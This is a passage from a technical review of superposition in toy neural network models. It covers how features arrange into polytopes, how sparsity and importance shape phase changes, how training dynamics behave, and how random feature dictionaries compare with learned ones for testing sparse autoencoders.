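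That step needs care, because the sum can be close to m even when the features don't form regular shapes. The shares in the irregular tetrahedron described earlier range from 0.62 to 0.88 but add up to 2.97 out of 3. Random directions also come close to the bound when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Clustering of individual D_i at particular fractions is much better evidence of regular shapes than the sum is.

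### Orthogonal blocks and the triangular bipyramid

The best arrangement of five charges on an ordinary sphere is a triangular bipyramid, with three points forming a triangle on the equator and one point at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found points at 2/3 and 1/2, rather than the line at 3/5 that one might expect from five features in three dimensions.

The features of the bipyramid get unequal shares because it consists of two orthogonal blocks. Every direction on the equator is perpendicular to the poles, so the three equatorial features overlap only with one another and get 2/3 each, as in any triangle. The two polar features overlap only with each other and get 1/2 each. The total is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which makes the average 3/5, although no feature has that share. The matrix F stretches the two blocks by different factors, 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the axis.

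Other solutions to the charge problem also split into smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces. The octahedron, the best arrangement for six points, is three perpendicular antipodal pairs, so each of the six features gets half a dimension. Elhage and colleagues call such a combination a tegum product, and they suggest that it explains why a network with 30 hidden dimensions produces shapes familiar from two and three dimensions. A 30-dimensional arrangement may often be a collection of these smaller shapes.

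Finding the blocks requires the individual overlaps, because different arrangements can have the same F and D_i. Thirty perpendicular antipodal pairs of unit length have F equal to twice the identity matrix and D_i = 1/2 for every feature, as does every other tight frame of 60 unit-length directions in 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues separated the blocks by drawing a graph that links features with non-zero overlap. Two features belong to different blocks if no chain of links connects them.

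Scherlis and colleagues saw the same preference for antipodal pairs when they varied the importance of one feature among six. In the ReLU model, that feature's share stayed close to 1/2 over a large region of sparsity and importance, with either three or five hidden dimensions. In their own quadratic model, the share changed more smoothly from 0 to 1.

### How general the shapes are

Outside researchers reproduced parts of these results before publication. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of feature dimensionality, and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the plot for the uniform experiment. The fractions are therefore unlikely to be the result of a programming error. But these replications used the same kind of model, so they can't show that other networks learn the same shapes.

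Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to the toy model, and wrote that some of the structure seems "too elegant to be true". They studied it anyway because any part that carried over to real networks could greatly help in understanding them. In their survey, Shi and colleagues also treat the catalogue of polytopes as tentative and emphasise that the arrangement changes with the training objective and the data.

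Ivanov and colleagues confirmed only in toy models that the shares add up to nearly m, and they are cautious about extending this result to language models. They think their results are so clean mainly because the toy model's training depends on W only through the table of overlaps. A layer inside a language model also has to supply later layers with what they need, and its loss may depend on more than overlaps.

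### Diffuse sharing

Even the toy model does not always form small blocks. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Bal trained it with 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features, at four levels of overcompleteness and seven of sparsity. In the most extreme setting, with 160 features at S = 0.99 and an average of 1.6 active per input, Bal reported a D_i of about 0.08 for every feature. This was below the 0.1 threshold for flagging a feature as possibly dropped, but the feature vectors had a mean squared length of about 1.40, so the model had stored the features.

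Bal describes this "diffuse sharing", in which each feature overlaps slightly with very many others, as a third regime alongside features with their own dimension and features in antipodal pairs. The diffuse arrangement works better here than filling the space with any of the shapes in the table. Its reconstruction loss was 0.136, whereas those shapes could store at most 53 features in 20 dimensions, and dropping the other 107 would alone add about 0.35 to the loss.

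The reported value of D_i, however, comes from a different formula. Bal prints

|W_i|² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

with W_i at its full length in the denominator, where the 2022 definition has the unit-length Ŵ_i. The two formulas agree for directions of length 1, which is why Bal's checks on perpendicular features and antipodal pairs gave the right answers. For other lengths, the printed value needs multiplying by |W_i|². Assuming that all the features have similar lengths, this gives 1.40 × 0.08, or about 0.11.

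Bal's results for dense features indicate that the experiments also used the printed formula. Bal reports a D_i above 0.9 for all 160 features at S = 0. Under the 2022 definition, the shares sum to at most 20, so no more than 22 features could exceed 0.9.

The missing normalisation also produces a supposed blind spot. Bal gives an example with two perpendicular features of length 1 and a third feature with the direction (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), which the model has in effect dropped. The printed formula gives the third feature a D_i of 1, as though it had its own dimension, while the 2022 definition gives 2 × 10⁻¹². The 2022 definition can still give 1 to a very short direction, but only if that direction is perpendicular to all the others, so it is still sensible to check |W_i|² separately, as Bal recommends.

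The corrected figure of 0.11 is above Bal's threshold, so the features would not have looked dropped when judged by D_i. It is fairly close to 0.125, the value for a tight frame of 160 features in 20 dimensions. Allowing for the rounding of 0.08, the features use between 84% and 95% of the available space. Random directions of equal length would also have a D_i of about 0.11 here, so this value is not evidence of a special arrangement.

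Bal left open whether diffuse sharing was already a known phase. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which the model drops some features, from full representation. Bal's extreme case is full representation, and it also fits Ivanov and colleagues' observation that very sparse features spread more widely and fall slightly short of the bound. More competition might still produce cleaner shapes, since Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later reported that structure often became more regular when more features competed for the same space, especially at high sparsity.

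## How sparsity, importance and training change the arrangement

The same model trained on the same loss can produce either antipodal pairs or Bal's diffuse arrangement. Which one appears depends on how often the features are active, how many there are, how important each one is, and how the training run went. This section covers only independent features and leaves correlation for later.

### Two features in one dimension

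Elhage and colleagues isolated the effects of sparsity and importance in a model with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions: one where the model drops the second feature, one where it stores the two features in opposite directions, and one where it drops the first and gives the second the whole dimension.

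A short calculation gives a similar map. With zero biases, directions of length 1 and values uniform between 0 and 1, the expected losses are:

- dropping the extra feature: Ip/3
- dropping the first feature: p/3
- an antipodal pair: p²(1 + I)/6

The pair has errors only when both features are active. Each readout is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6.

The pair has the lowest loss when p < 2I/(1 + I) if the extra feature is the less important one, and when p < 2/(1 + I) if it is the more important one. At equal importance, both conditions reduce to the earlier result that sharing gives the lowest loss at any p below 1. When one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing gives the lowest loss only below p = 0.18. The benefit of sharing depends on the importance of the feature that the model would otherwise drop, but the interference also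 harms the more important feature.

The change from one region to the next is abrupt because two loss curves cross. For I = 0.5, dropping the extra feature gives a loss of p/6 and the pair gives a loss of p²/4, which are equal at p = 2/3. As p rises past 2/3, the lowest available loss changes continuously, but its slope jumps from 1/3 to 1/6 and the best weight for the extra feature jumps from −1 to 0. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

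Shi and colleagues point out that trained diagrams show the solutions training reached, while calculated diagrams compare a few arrangements picked in advance. Neither kind establishes the best possible solution.

In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact expected loss for every choice of the two weights, leaving out the biases. He found that in some transitions the best weights change gradually from one arrangement towards another. This explains why the trained diagram is blurred around the point where the three regions meet.

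McGrath also found a fourth arrangement, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and usually active, the best weights are both close to 1/√2, so the features share one direction and each readout is the average of the two values. With equal importance, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the antipodal pair's p²/3 once p exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57).

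If the model has biases, the confused arrangement only ties with dropping a feature, because a model that drops one feature can use a bias to output that feature's mean, p/2, which also gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Kshitij Sachan, who also replicated the phase diagrams, found that they looked quite different with other activation functions in place of the ReLU.

### Three features in two dimensions

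The second phase diagram is for a model with three features and two hidden dimensions. Two features have importance 1, and the third has importance I. Elhage and colleagues compared four candidate arrangements, whose losses follow from the same assumptions as before.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Extra feature dropped | Ip/3 |
| One of the other two dropped | p/3 |
| Extra feature opposite one of the others | p²(1 + I)/6 |
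| Other two opposite each other, extra feature alone | p²/3 |

When I is below 1, the extra feature joins an antipodal pair if p < 2I/(1 + I), and otherwise the model drops it. When I is above 1, the last row has the lowest loss at every p below 1, so the extra feature gets its own dimension and the other two share one. In both cases, the most important feature gets its own dimension.

Elhage and colleagues left the triangle out of this comparison. For three equally important features, the same calculation gives the regular triangle a loss of 3p²/8 + p³/8, slightly more than the p²/3 of a pair plus a private dimension, even though the triangle's total squared overlap is lower. Because the ReLU stops a readout at zero, the error that interference causes in an active feature can never exceed that feature's value. With this cap, one large negative overlap adds less loss than three moderate ones.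 Trained models with many features do form triangles, so when arrangements are this close in loss, adjustments to length and bias probably determine which one a model learns.

### Graded importance

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the model stored the five most important along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, as a linear model would. As the features became sparser, the model stored more of them, at first in antipodal pairs and later in other shapes. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the sharing gradually spread to the most important ones. A model with 80 features, 20 dimensions and an importance factor of 0.9 behaved in much the same way.

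The two-feature losses explain this order. To store a sixth feature, the model has to make one of the first five share its dimension, and choosing the fifth does the least damage. The sixth is 0.7 times as important as the fifth, so storing it reduces the total loss only when p is below 0.82. To store a seventh, the model must make the fourth share too, which reduces the loss only when p is below 0.51. The thresholds for the eighth and ninth are 0.29 and 0.15. Storing a tenth requires the most important feature to share its dimension, and the threshold is 0.08. These figures assume zero biases and allow only antipodal pairs, so they are a guide to the order but not to the exact points at which a trained model switches.

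In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal trained a more crowded model, with 32 features in 8 hidden dimensions, at sparsity S = 0.95. Each feature was 0.9 times as important as the one before. The model dropped the 10 least important features almost completely and kept the other 22, although nothing in the setup specified a cutoff.

Eight dimensions can hold at most 16 features without positive overlap, so some of the 22 stored features must overlap positively. On average, each has 0.36 of a dimension, less than the 0.4 in a pentagon. But the trained dictionary does not divide the space evenly. Six of the nine most important features form three antipodal pairs, with cosines at or below −0.999. If each pair has a line to itself, its features have 0.5 of a dimension each, while the other 16 stored features share five dimensions, or 0.31 each.

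### One odd feature in a pentagon

Features can also differ in how often they are active. Five equal features with activation probability p = 0.05 form a regular pentagon in a plane. Elhage and colleagues started from this arrangement and changed the activation probability of one feature. The other four directions moved away from that feature when it was active more often and moved closer when it was active less often.

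The pentagon stretches smoothly until the odd feature is so rare that the model stops representing it, and the remaining four features form two antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss, but they also plotted the rejected solutions. These formed a separate loss curve for each shape, and the two curves crossed where the arrangement changed.

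The one-active losses from earlier give a rough estimate of how rare a feature must be before dropping it gives a lower loss. The pentagon's loss is 0.24 units, or about 0.048 for each of its five features. Two antipodal pairs have a loss of one unit for the dropped feature and none for the other four. If the odd feature is active r times as often as each of the others, the total loss is 0.048(4 + r) for the pentagon and r for the pairs, so the pairs have the lower loss when r is below about 0.2. This estimate ignores the stretching, which favours the pentagon, and inputs with two active features, which favour the pairs.

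### Dropping some of many identical features

A model may drop many features even when all of them are equally important and equally sparse. *Emergent phases of superposition* reports toy models with 10,000 identical features, of which an average of 50 were active per input. In narrow models, the feature directions split into two groups, one with lengths near zero and one with lengths around 1. As the width m increased, more features joined the second group, until all the directions had about the same length.

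The critical width, at which the model stores every feature, depends on how the error from dropping a feature compares with the error from storing it. Dropping a feature adds an error proportional to p, whatever the width. A stored feature's readout picks up noise from all the other active features, with a variance roughly proportional to E/m if E features are active on average. Because a sparse feature is nearly always absent, its bias must be negative enough to suppress almost all of this noise. If the noise is approximately normal, this takes a bias of about √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations. The bias then distorts the readout when the feature is present. Lengthening the feature's direction only partly compensates, which leaves an error proportional to p(E/m) log(1/p).

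The loss from dropping features and the loss from noise are comparable when the width m is about E log(n/E), up to a constant factor, where n is the number of features and E is the number active. For 10,000 features with 50 active, E log(n/E) is about 265. Below this width, the model does better by dropping some features, which reduces the noise for the rest.

At a fixed activation probability, E is pn, so the critical width grows in proportion to the number of features. The formula fits the smaller experiments, though the theory assumes large models. Elhage and colleagues' model had 400 features and p = 0.05, which gives a critical width of 60. This is twice the model's 30 dimensions, and the model dropped most features. Bal's model had 160 features, with 1.6 active on average, which gives a critical width of about 7. This is well below the model's 20 dimensions, and the model stored all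 the features.

In the same experiments, when features have unequal activation probabilities, widening the model adds them from most to least frequent. A more frequent feature gets a larger share of the space, a shorter direction and a bias closer to zero. It has less interference and so needs less filtering, as one would expect from the stretched pentagon. With unequal frequencies, the model must be wider to store every feature, because the rarest are the least worth storing, but the total loss is lower.

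### Bal's replication across sparsity and overcompleteness

Bal's experiments with equally important features in 20 dimensions also show when features begin to share dimensions. The table gives the fraction of "dedicated" features, which Bal defined as those with a feature dimensionality above 0.9, averaged over three random seeds.

| Sparsity S | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
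| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top row results from the missing normalisation in Bal's formula. A dense model behaves almost linearly, so its table of overlaps W^T W is close to a projection matrix (a symmetric matrix equal to its own square). For such a matrix, the sum of (W_i·W_j)² over all j is exactly |W_i|². Bal's formula divides |W_i|² by this sum, so every feature scores 1. Under the 2022 definition, the average feature would get 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of a dimension in the three columns.

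A value of 1.00 in this table therefore indicates that the model is still compressing its input linearly and mixing the features freely. Values below 1.00 indicate that it has begun to rely on the ReLU. The zeros from S = 0.8 upwards show that no feature had a dimension to itself, because a feature of length 1 that did would score 1 under either formula.

In Bal's table, greater overcompleteness requires more sparsity before superposition takes over, contrary to the table's caption. At S = 0.3, the change is well advanced with 40 features but has not started with 80 or 160. The likely reason is that more features are active at once, on average 112 of the 160 compared with 28 of the 40. With that many contributions in every readout, the ReLU can do little to separate them.

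### Too few training steps

Bal also ran a control with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Every feature can have its own perpendicular direction, so a fully trained model should show no sharing at any sparsity. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at S = 0.95, and 82% at S = 0.99. When Bal retrained these models for 8,000 steps, the sharing disappeared and the loss fell to almost zero.

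A feature that is active on 1% of inputs contributes to the gradient only on those inputs, so its direction takes longer to settle. A fixed number of training steps can therefore be enough for dense features but too few for sparse ones. Because one also expects superposition at high sparsity, it is easy to mistake unfinished training for superposition unless the experiment includes a case with room for every feature. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah noted that longer training seemed to produce cleaner shapes.

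Features can also share neurons for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many dimensions as features. Random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there.

### Sudden changes during training

The abrupt changes between arrangements also occur within a single training run. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature in a model that ended with all its features in antipodal pairs. Some features jumped from one level to another or swapped places, rather than drifting smoothly towards the final value of 1/2. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small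 jumps. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing also reproduced the jumps.

McGrath's calculation suggests why training may settle near a worse arrangement first and move to a better one later, or never. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two separate minima, even with two features in one dimension. Training sometimes reaches the better minimum from a considerably smaller set of starting weights than the worse one.

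Chen and colleagues studied these stopping points for six features in a plane, on data with exactly one active feature per input. The two antipodal pairs, the pentagon and the hexagon are all critical points of the loss, so the gradient vanishes there and training slows down nearby. The antipodal pairs and the pentagon each leave out at least one feature and have variants in which a dropped feature has a positive bias. The antipodal pairs also have variants in which large negative biases turn off one or more of the four stored features. Together, these arrangements and their variants make up 18 known families of critical points.

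When trained from 400 different starting points, the model spent most of its time on plateaus, where the loss barely changed. The losses on these plateaus matched those of the known critical points. Some runs never got beyond two antipodal pairs, in some cases with one or two of the four features turned off.

Chen and colleagues compared training with Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given a set of training examples. This probability is higher for settings with a low loss, but also for arrangements that leave more of the weights free to vary. A pentagon leaves the direction and bias of the sixth feature largely free, while a hexagon constrains them. The theory predicted that the pentagon would be more probable below about 600 examples and the hexagon above that. Their samples from the distribution switched from pentagon to hexagon between 600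 and 700 examples. Training never made this switch, even though it used 1,000 examples.

A run can get stuck at the pentagon, whose directions have length 1.17 and whose biases are −0.28. If the sixth feature has a direction shorter than 0.24 and a bias below −0.28, its overlaps with the other five are too small to push any readout above zero, and its own readout is always zero. Small changes to its direction or bias don't affect the output, so the gradient for this feature is exactly zero and training cannot recover it.

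### Starting weights and optimisers

*Feature Geometry in Toy Models* gives direct evidence that the starting weights can decide whether six features in a plane end up as a pentagon or a hexagon. In a run that produced a pentagon, one feature was not learned, and it had a high loss but a very small gradient from the start. Jain repeated the run, replacing only that feature's starting weights with those from a run that had produced a hexagon, and the result was a hexagon.

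The arrangement also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In Jain's tests of four optimisers, plain stochastic gradient descent left features unlearned and produced no superposition at any setting tried. Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each weight, all produced superposition, and whether the features formed a pentagon or a hexagon depended on the combination of optimiser and seed. This is a small study by one person, but its results are consistent with the flat region around the pentagon.

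Elhage and colleagues found optimisation much harder in two dimensions than even in three, so they reported the best of several runs. For a related model with a ReLU on its five hidden neurons, they trained 1,000 copies at each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. They noted that typical solutions were often similar but less structured. Published pictures of the shapes therefore tend to be tidier than the result of a single run.

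Even with more dimensions, the learned arrangement still depends partly on the starting point. Ivanov and colleagues argue that, in an idealised version of gradient descent, tight frames that use all the available space are stable end points of training. But many tight frames fit the same space, and their stability does not determine which one a given run will reach.

### Small training sets

Elhage and colleagues drew fresh inputs throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the toy model on a fixed set of T examples. They used 10,000 features, S = 0.999 and mostly two hidden dimensions, and rescaled every input to length 1.

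With a small training set, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The model had memorised the examples and arranged them as it would otherwise arrange features. With a large training set, five of the features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell again.

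In these runs, the pentagon of features appeared with about 5,000 or more examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and needed about 20,000, and neither side could explain the difference. Jermyn then varied the sparsity and found that models with two hidden dimensions switched to storing features once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not change this threshold.

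Repeated examples can also displace features. In one of Jermyn's runs, an example that occurred five times among 30,000 occupied one corner of the pentagon, and features occupied the other four. When more than five examples were repeated, memorised examples occupied all five corners. Even a well-trained model can contain regularly arranged directions that do not correspond to any feature in the data.

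### Choosing a learned dictionary

Anyone who wants to plant learned directions in a dictionary test has to choose an arrangement by setting the number of features and dimensions, the activation probabilities, the importances, the distribution of values, the amount of data, the number of steps, the optimiser and the rule for selecting among runs. Even with identical data settings, six features in a plane can form a pentagon with one feature missing or a hexagon with all six. An SAE could recover every direction in one of these dictionaries and miss some in the other, so a result for a single trained toy model does not show how the method performs on learned directions in general.

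## How random directions differ from learned ones

Planting random directions avoids all of these choices. Conjecture's 2022 report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. In the comments, a reader asked why the team had not used directions learned by a toy model, which seemed more realistic than directions constructed by hand. Co-author Lee Sharkey replied that the corners of the learned polytopes are roughly the points on a sphere that lie as far apart as possible, and that random points in 256 dimensions achieve approximately the same thing without the need to train another large matrix. He also thought the polytopes were unrealistic, but said he could be convinced otherwise.

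The reader was almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt. Sharkey later named Greenblatt and Tom Lieberum as the critics of his synthetic data, and he mentioned his discussion with Greenblatt while answering the other critique. That critique, evidently Lieberum's, included the point that a toy model trained with only twice as many features as dimensions would mostly form antipodal pairs. Its author later became less sure how much this mattered. Sharkey became less confident in his method after the criticism, though he was unsure whether the difference affected his experiments.

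His reply is a claim about distances between points, and one can check it by calculation.

### The overlap of two random directions

Two independent random unit vectors u and v in m dimensions have an overlap that is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√m. Rotating the space does not change the overlap, so we can assume v lies along the first axis, which makes the overlap equal to the first coordinate of u. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero. The squares of u's m coordinates add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/m. For large m, the overlap is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√m.

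In 256 dimensions the typical overlap is 1/16, or about 0.06, and 95% of pairs are within about 7 degrees of perpendicular. More generally, *Random Point Sets on the Sphere* (2015) shows that in m dimensions, when m is large, the angle between two random directions is very likely to be within √(c log m / m) radians of a right angle, for a suitable constant c. Most pairs in a large random dictionary are therefore nearly perpendicular.

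*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) also derives the distributions of the smallest and largest angles between random directions. Conjecture's 512 directions form 130,816 pairs. In a typical draw, the closest pair has an overlap of about 0.27, or an angle of 74 degrees. The best possible arrangement of 512 points in 256 dimensions consists of 256 perpendicular antipodal pairs, and its smallest angle is 90 degrees. So Sharkey was roughly right that random points stay far apart. But the most nearly opposite pair in a typical draw is only about 106 degrees apart, whereas in the best arrangement every direction has an exact opposite.

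### Total squared overlap

A dictionary of n random directions has n(n − 1) overlaps, counting each pair twice, and each squared overlap averages 1/m. The expected sum of the squared overlaps is therefore n(n − 1)/m.

The smallest possible total follows from the matrix F = WW^T, which stretches the hidden space by m factors along m perpendicular directions. For feature directions of length 1, these factors add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries in the table of overlaps W^T W. Because the factors have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal n/m, which gives n²/m. *Random Tight Frames* (2011) states the same minimum for n ≥ m. Subtracting the table's n diagonal entries, which all equal 1, leaves n(n − m)/m as the smallest total.

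The factors are all equal exactly when the directions form a tight frame. Benedetto and Fickus obtained these frames by letting the directions repel one another like charges on a sphere, in a 2003 result that *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (2021) discusses. Their argument also proves that such frames exist, so the minimum is attainable. For five directions in a plane, the two formulas give 7.5 for the pentagon and an average of 10 for random draws.

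Dividing one formula by the other shows that a random dictionary exceeds the minimum by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − m). The table gives the approximate values for a large space.

| Overcompleteness n/m | Least squared overlap per feature | Random squared overlap per feature | Random total relative to the least | Average D_i, tight frame | Average D_i, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
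| 8 | 7 | 8 | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 21 | 20 | 21 | 1.05 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 32 | 31 | 32 | 1.03 | 0.031 | 0.030 |

On this measure, random directions become a better substitute for a tight frame as overcompleteness grows. They have twice the minimum overlap at Conjecture's ratio of 2, but only 3% more than the minimum at 32, the ratio Korznikov and colleagues tested.

The absolute excess, however, is n(m − 1)/m in total, or almost exactly 1 per feature at every ratio. The relative excess falls only because the unavoidable overlap grows. The excess comes from the unevenness of a random draw, since it equals the sum of the squared differences between F's stretch factors and their average. At n = 2m in a large space, the factors range from about 0.17 to 5.8 around an average of 2, so the dictionary's total squared projection onto some lines through the hidden space is over thirty times that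 onto others.

The feature dimensionalities in the last two columns follow from the same sums. A random direction has a D_i of about 1/(1 + (n − 1)/m), because each of the n − 1 other directions adds about 1/m to the denominator. The total over all features is about n/(n + m) of the available dimensions, which is two thirds when n/m = 2 and 97% when n/m = 32.

### Bal's diffuse regime

The formula gives a D_i of 0.112 for 160 random directions in 20 dimensions, about the same as the corrected value for the diffuse arrangement in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The spread of D_i between features could distinguish a random dictionary from a tight frame better than the average does. Every feature has the same D_i in a tight frame of equal-length directions, whereas a random dictionary of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.010, so most features fall between 0.09 and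 0.13. Bal describes a tight cluster, but the values from a random dictionary would also look tightly clustered on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither statistic suggests that a random dictionary would misrepresent this model, though testing this would require the individual overlaps.

### Positive and negative overlaps

The ReLU model's loss depends on the sign of each overlap, which squaring removes. On average, half of the overlaps in a random dictionary are positive, because a direction u and its opposite −u are equally likely and give overlaps of opposite sign. When one feature is active and biases are zero, the expected interference is therefore half the total squared overlap, or n(n − 1)/(2m) in the units used earlier, where dropping a feature adds 1 to the loss. A learned dictionary of m perpendicular antipodal pairs, the largest that can avoid positive overlap, has none of this interference.

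Reducing the total to its minimum would not close the gap. For n = 2m, a tight frame can consist of antipodal pairs or spread its overlap thinly over all pairs of features, with roughly balanced signs. Both have the minimum total of n and a D_i of 1/2 for every feature. With zero biases, the antipodal pairs have no one-active interference, while the thinly spread frame has about n/2, as much as dropping half the features.

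The average overlap between n feature directions cannot be below −1/(n − 1). The entries of W^T W sum to the squared length of the sum of all the feature directions, which cannot be negative. The diagonal contributes n, so the other n(n − 1) entries must sum to at least −n. Antipodal pairs reach this limit with n entries of −1 and the rest summing to zero. For 160 features in 20 dimensions, the average overlap must be at least −0.006, whereas the typical size of an overlap is about 0.22. If the overlaps are all of similar size, nearly half of them must then be positive. When a crowded learned dictionary spreads its overlaps widely, their signs can therefore differ from those in a random dictionary much less than they could with two features per dimension.

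*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* reports a related result for a toy model with separate matrices for writing features into the hidden space and reading them out. The product of the two matrices, which plays the role of W^T W, has equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that average zero. The product would also have these properties if the directions were random. The analysis is heuristic and applies to very large models, so it supports Sharkey's substitution mainly for crowded spaces.

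### Few partners or many

A feature in an antipodal pair has all of its squared overlap with one partner, while a feature in a pentagon block has it spread across four others. Ivanov and colleagues describe features in different blocks as no longer trading capacity, which means that rearranging the features in one block doesn't change the shares in another.

A random dictionary has no blocks. For 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, each feature has a total squared overlap of about 2 with the other 99. The largest overlap typically contributes only 7% of this total, and the largest dozen or so contribute half. Linking features with non-zero overlap, as Elhage and colleagues did to separate the blocks, would connect all 100 into one group.

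A random feature direction overlaps slightly with all the others, so the feature's readout is slightly wrong whenever any other feature is active. In an antipodal pair, only a feature's partner can disturb its readout. The average squared overlap does not measure this difference, because one overlap of size 1 and a hundred of size 0.1 have the same sum of squares.

Random directions also don't depend on how often each feature occurs. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models whose features had unequal activation probabilities. To make the models store nearly all features, they changed the optimiser to push every direction towards length 1. After training, the most frequent features had directions longer than 1 and small overlaps with one another, while rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps. Random directions could match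 the average overlap of these learned directions, but the more frequent features would not tend to have the smaller overlaps.

### The largest overlap and the Welch bound

The coherence of a dictionary is its largest unsigned overlap. It is popular in sparse recovery, the study of how to reconstruct a sparse vector from few measurements, because a low coherence guarantees that no two features are easy to confuse. If n(n − 1) squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, the largest of them must be at least as big as their average. This gives the Welch bound:

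coherence ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, the typical size of a random overlap. Only an equiangular tight frame, whose overlaps all have the same size, reaches the bound. Liu and colleagues note that in real space such a frame can have at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, and for many combinations of n and m below this limit, no such frame exists.

The coherence of random dictionaries is well above the lower bound because their overlaps vary in size. For 100 directions in 50 dimensions, the bound is 0.10 and a typical random draw has a coherence of 0.51. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is also 0.10 and the coherence is about 0.50. A learned dictionary of fifty antipodal pairs has a coherence of 1, the worst possible value. The random dictionary is therefore much better by this measure, although the learned one has no positive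 overlaps.

Coherence and the toy model's loss disagree because coherence, unlike the loss, counts an overlap of −1 as being as bad as one of +1 and depends only on the worst pair.

For six directions in three dimensions, the two goals lead to different arrangements. The octahedron gives three perpendicular antipodal pairs. The icosahedron has twelve corners that form six opposite pairs, and taking one corner from each pair gives six directions whose overlaps are all +0.447 or −0.447. The magnitude 0.447 equals the Welch bound for n = 6 and m = 3, so no arrangement has a lower coherence. Both arrangements are tight frames with a total squared overlap of 6 and a D_i of 1/2 for every feature.

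The signs of the overlaps depend on which corner is taken from each opposite pair. Because the overlaps must add up to at least −6 when each pair counts twice, at least five of the fifteen pairs must be positive. The bottom corner and the five corners around the top reach this minimum. Each positive overlap contributes 0.2 twice, so the one-active interference is 2, compared with 0 for the octahedron. With zero biases, the arrangement with the lowest coherence therefore performs as badly as dropping two of the six features.

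*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a general version of this sign balance. In an equiangular tight frame with more than m + 1 directions, at most one direction can have overlaps that are mostly positive or mostly negative. In the example, that direction is the bottom corner, whose five overlaps are all negative. The other five directions each have two positive and three negative overlaps. Only the frames with m + 1 directions, the simplexes, can have overlaps that are all negative.

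Low coherence is the right goal for a different task in the same work, where features are either 0 or 1 and each readout only has to be positive when its feature is active and non-positive otherwise. If one feature is active, a negative bias slightly larger in magnitude than the coherence removes all interference and leaves that feature's readout positive. If several are active, their interference can add up, and equally small overlaps limit the worst case. The toy model instead has to reproduce each feature's value, which may be close to zero, and a bias large enough to remove an overlap of 0.447 also erases weak activations. Its loss is also an average over inputs, so an arrangement that fails badly on a few rare combinations can still have the lowest loss.

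Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that training can nevertheless approach low coherence. They counted features as strongly represented if their directions were longer than 1. The number of these features was about m²/2, close to the limit for equiangular frames, until it reached the total number of features. Their average squared overlap matched the square of the Welch bound, but this alone is weak evidence of a special arrangement because random directions have nearly the same average. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the squared bound is 0.0090 and the random average is 0.0100, a difference of only 10%. Stronger evidence is that the learned directions, while not a perfect equiangular frame, were much closer to one than the random starting weights were. Training in a crowded space thus seems to even out the sizes of the overlaps, which a random draw does not do.

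### One hundred features in fifty dimensions

All of these differences appear in a dictionary with n = 100 and m = 50. The idealised learned example has 50 perpendicular antipodal pairs of directions of length 1, the arrangement Elhage and colleagues found on their broad plateau at two features per dimension. The random example has 100 independent directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. The next table sorts the 4,950 pairs of directions in each example by the size of their overlap. The random column gives expected counts, with half of each count expected to be positive overlaps and half negative.

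| Size of overlap | Antipodal pairs | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 4,900 | 0 |
| Up to 0.1 | 0 | 2,549 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 1,612 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 | 628 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 | 143 |
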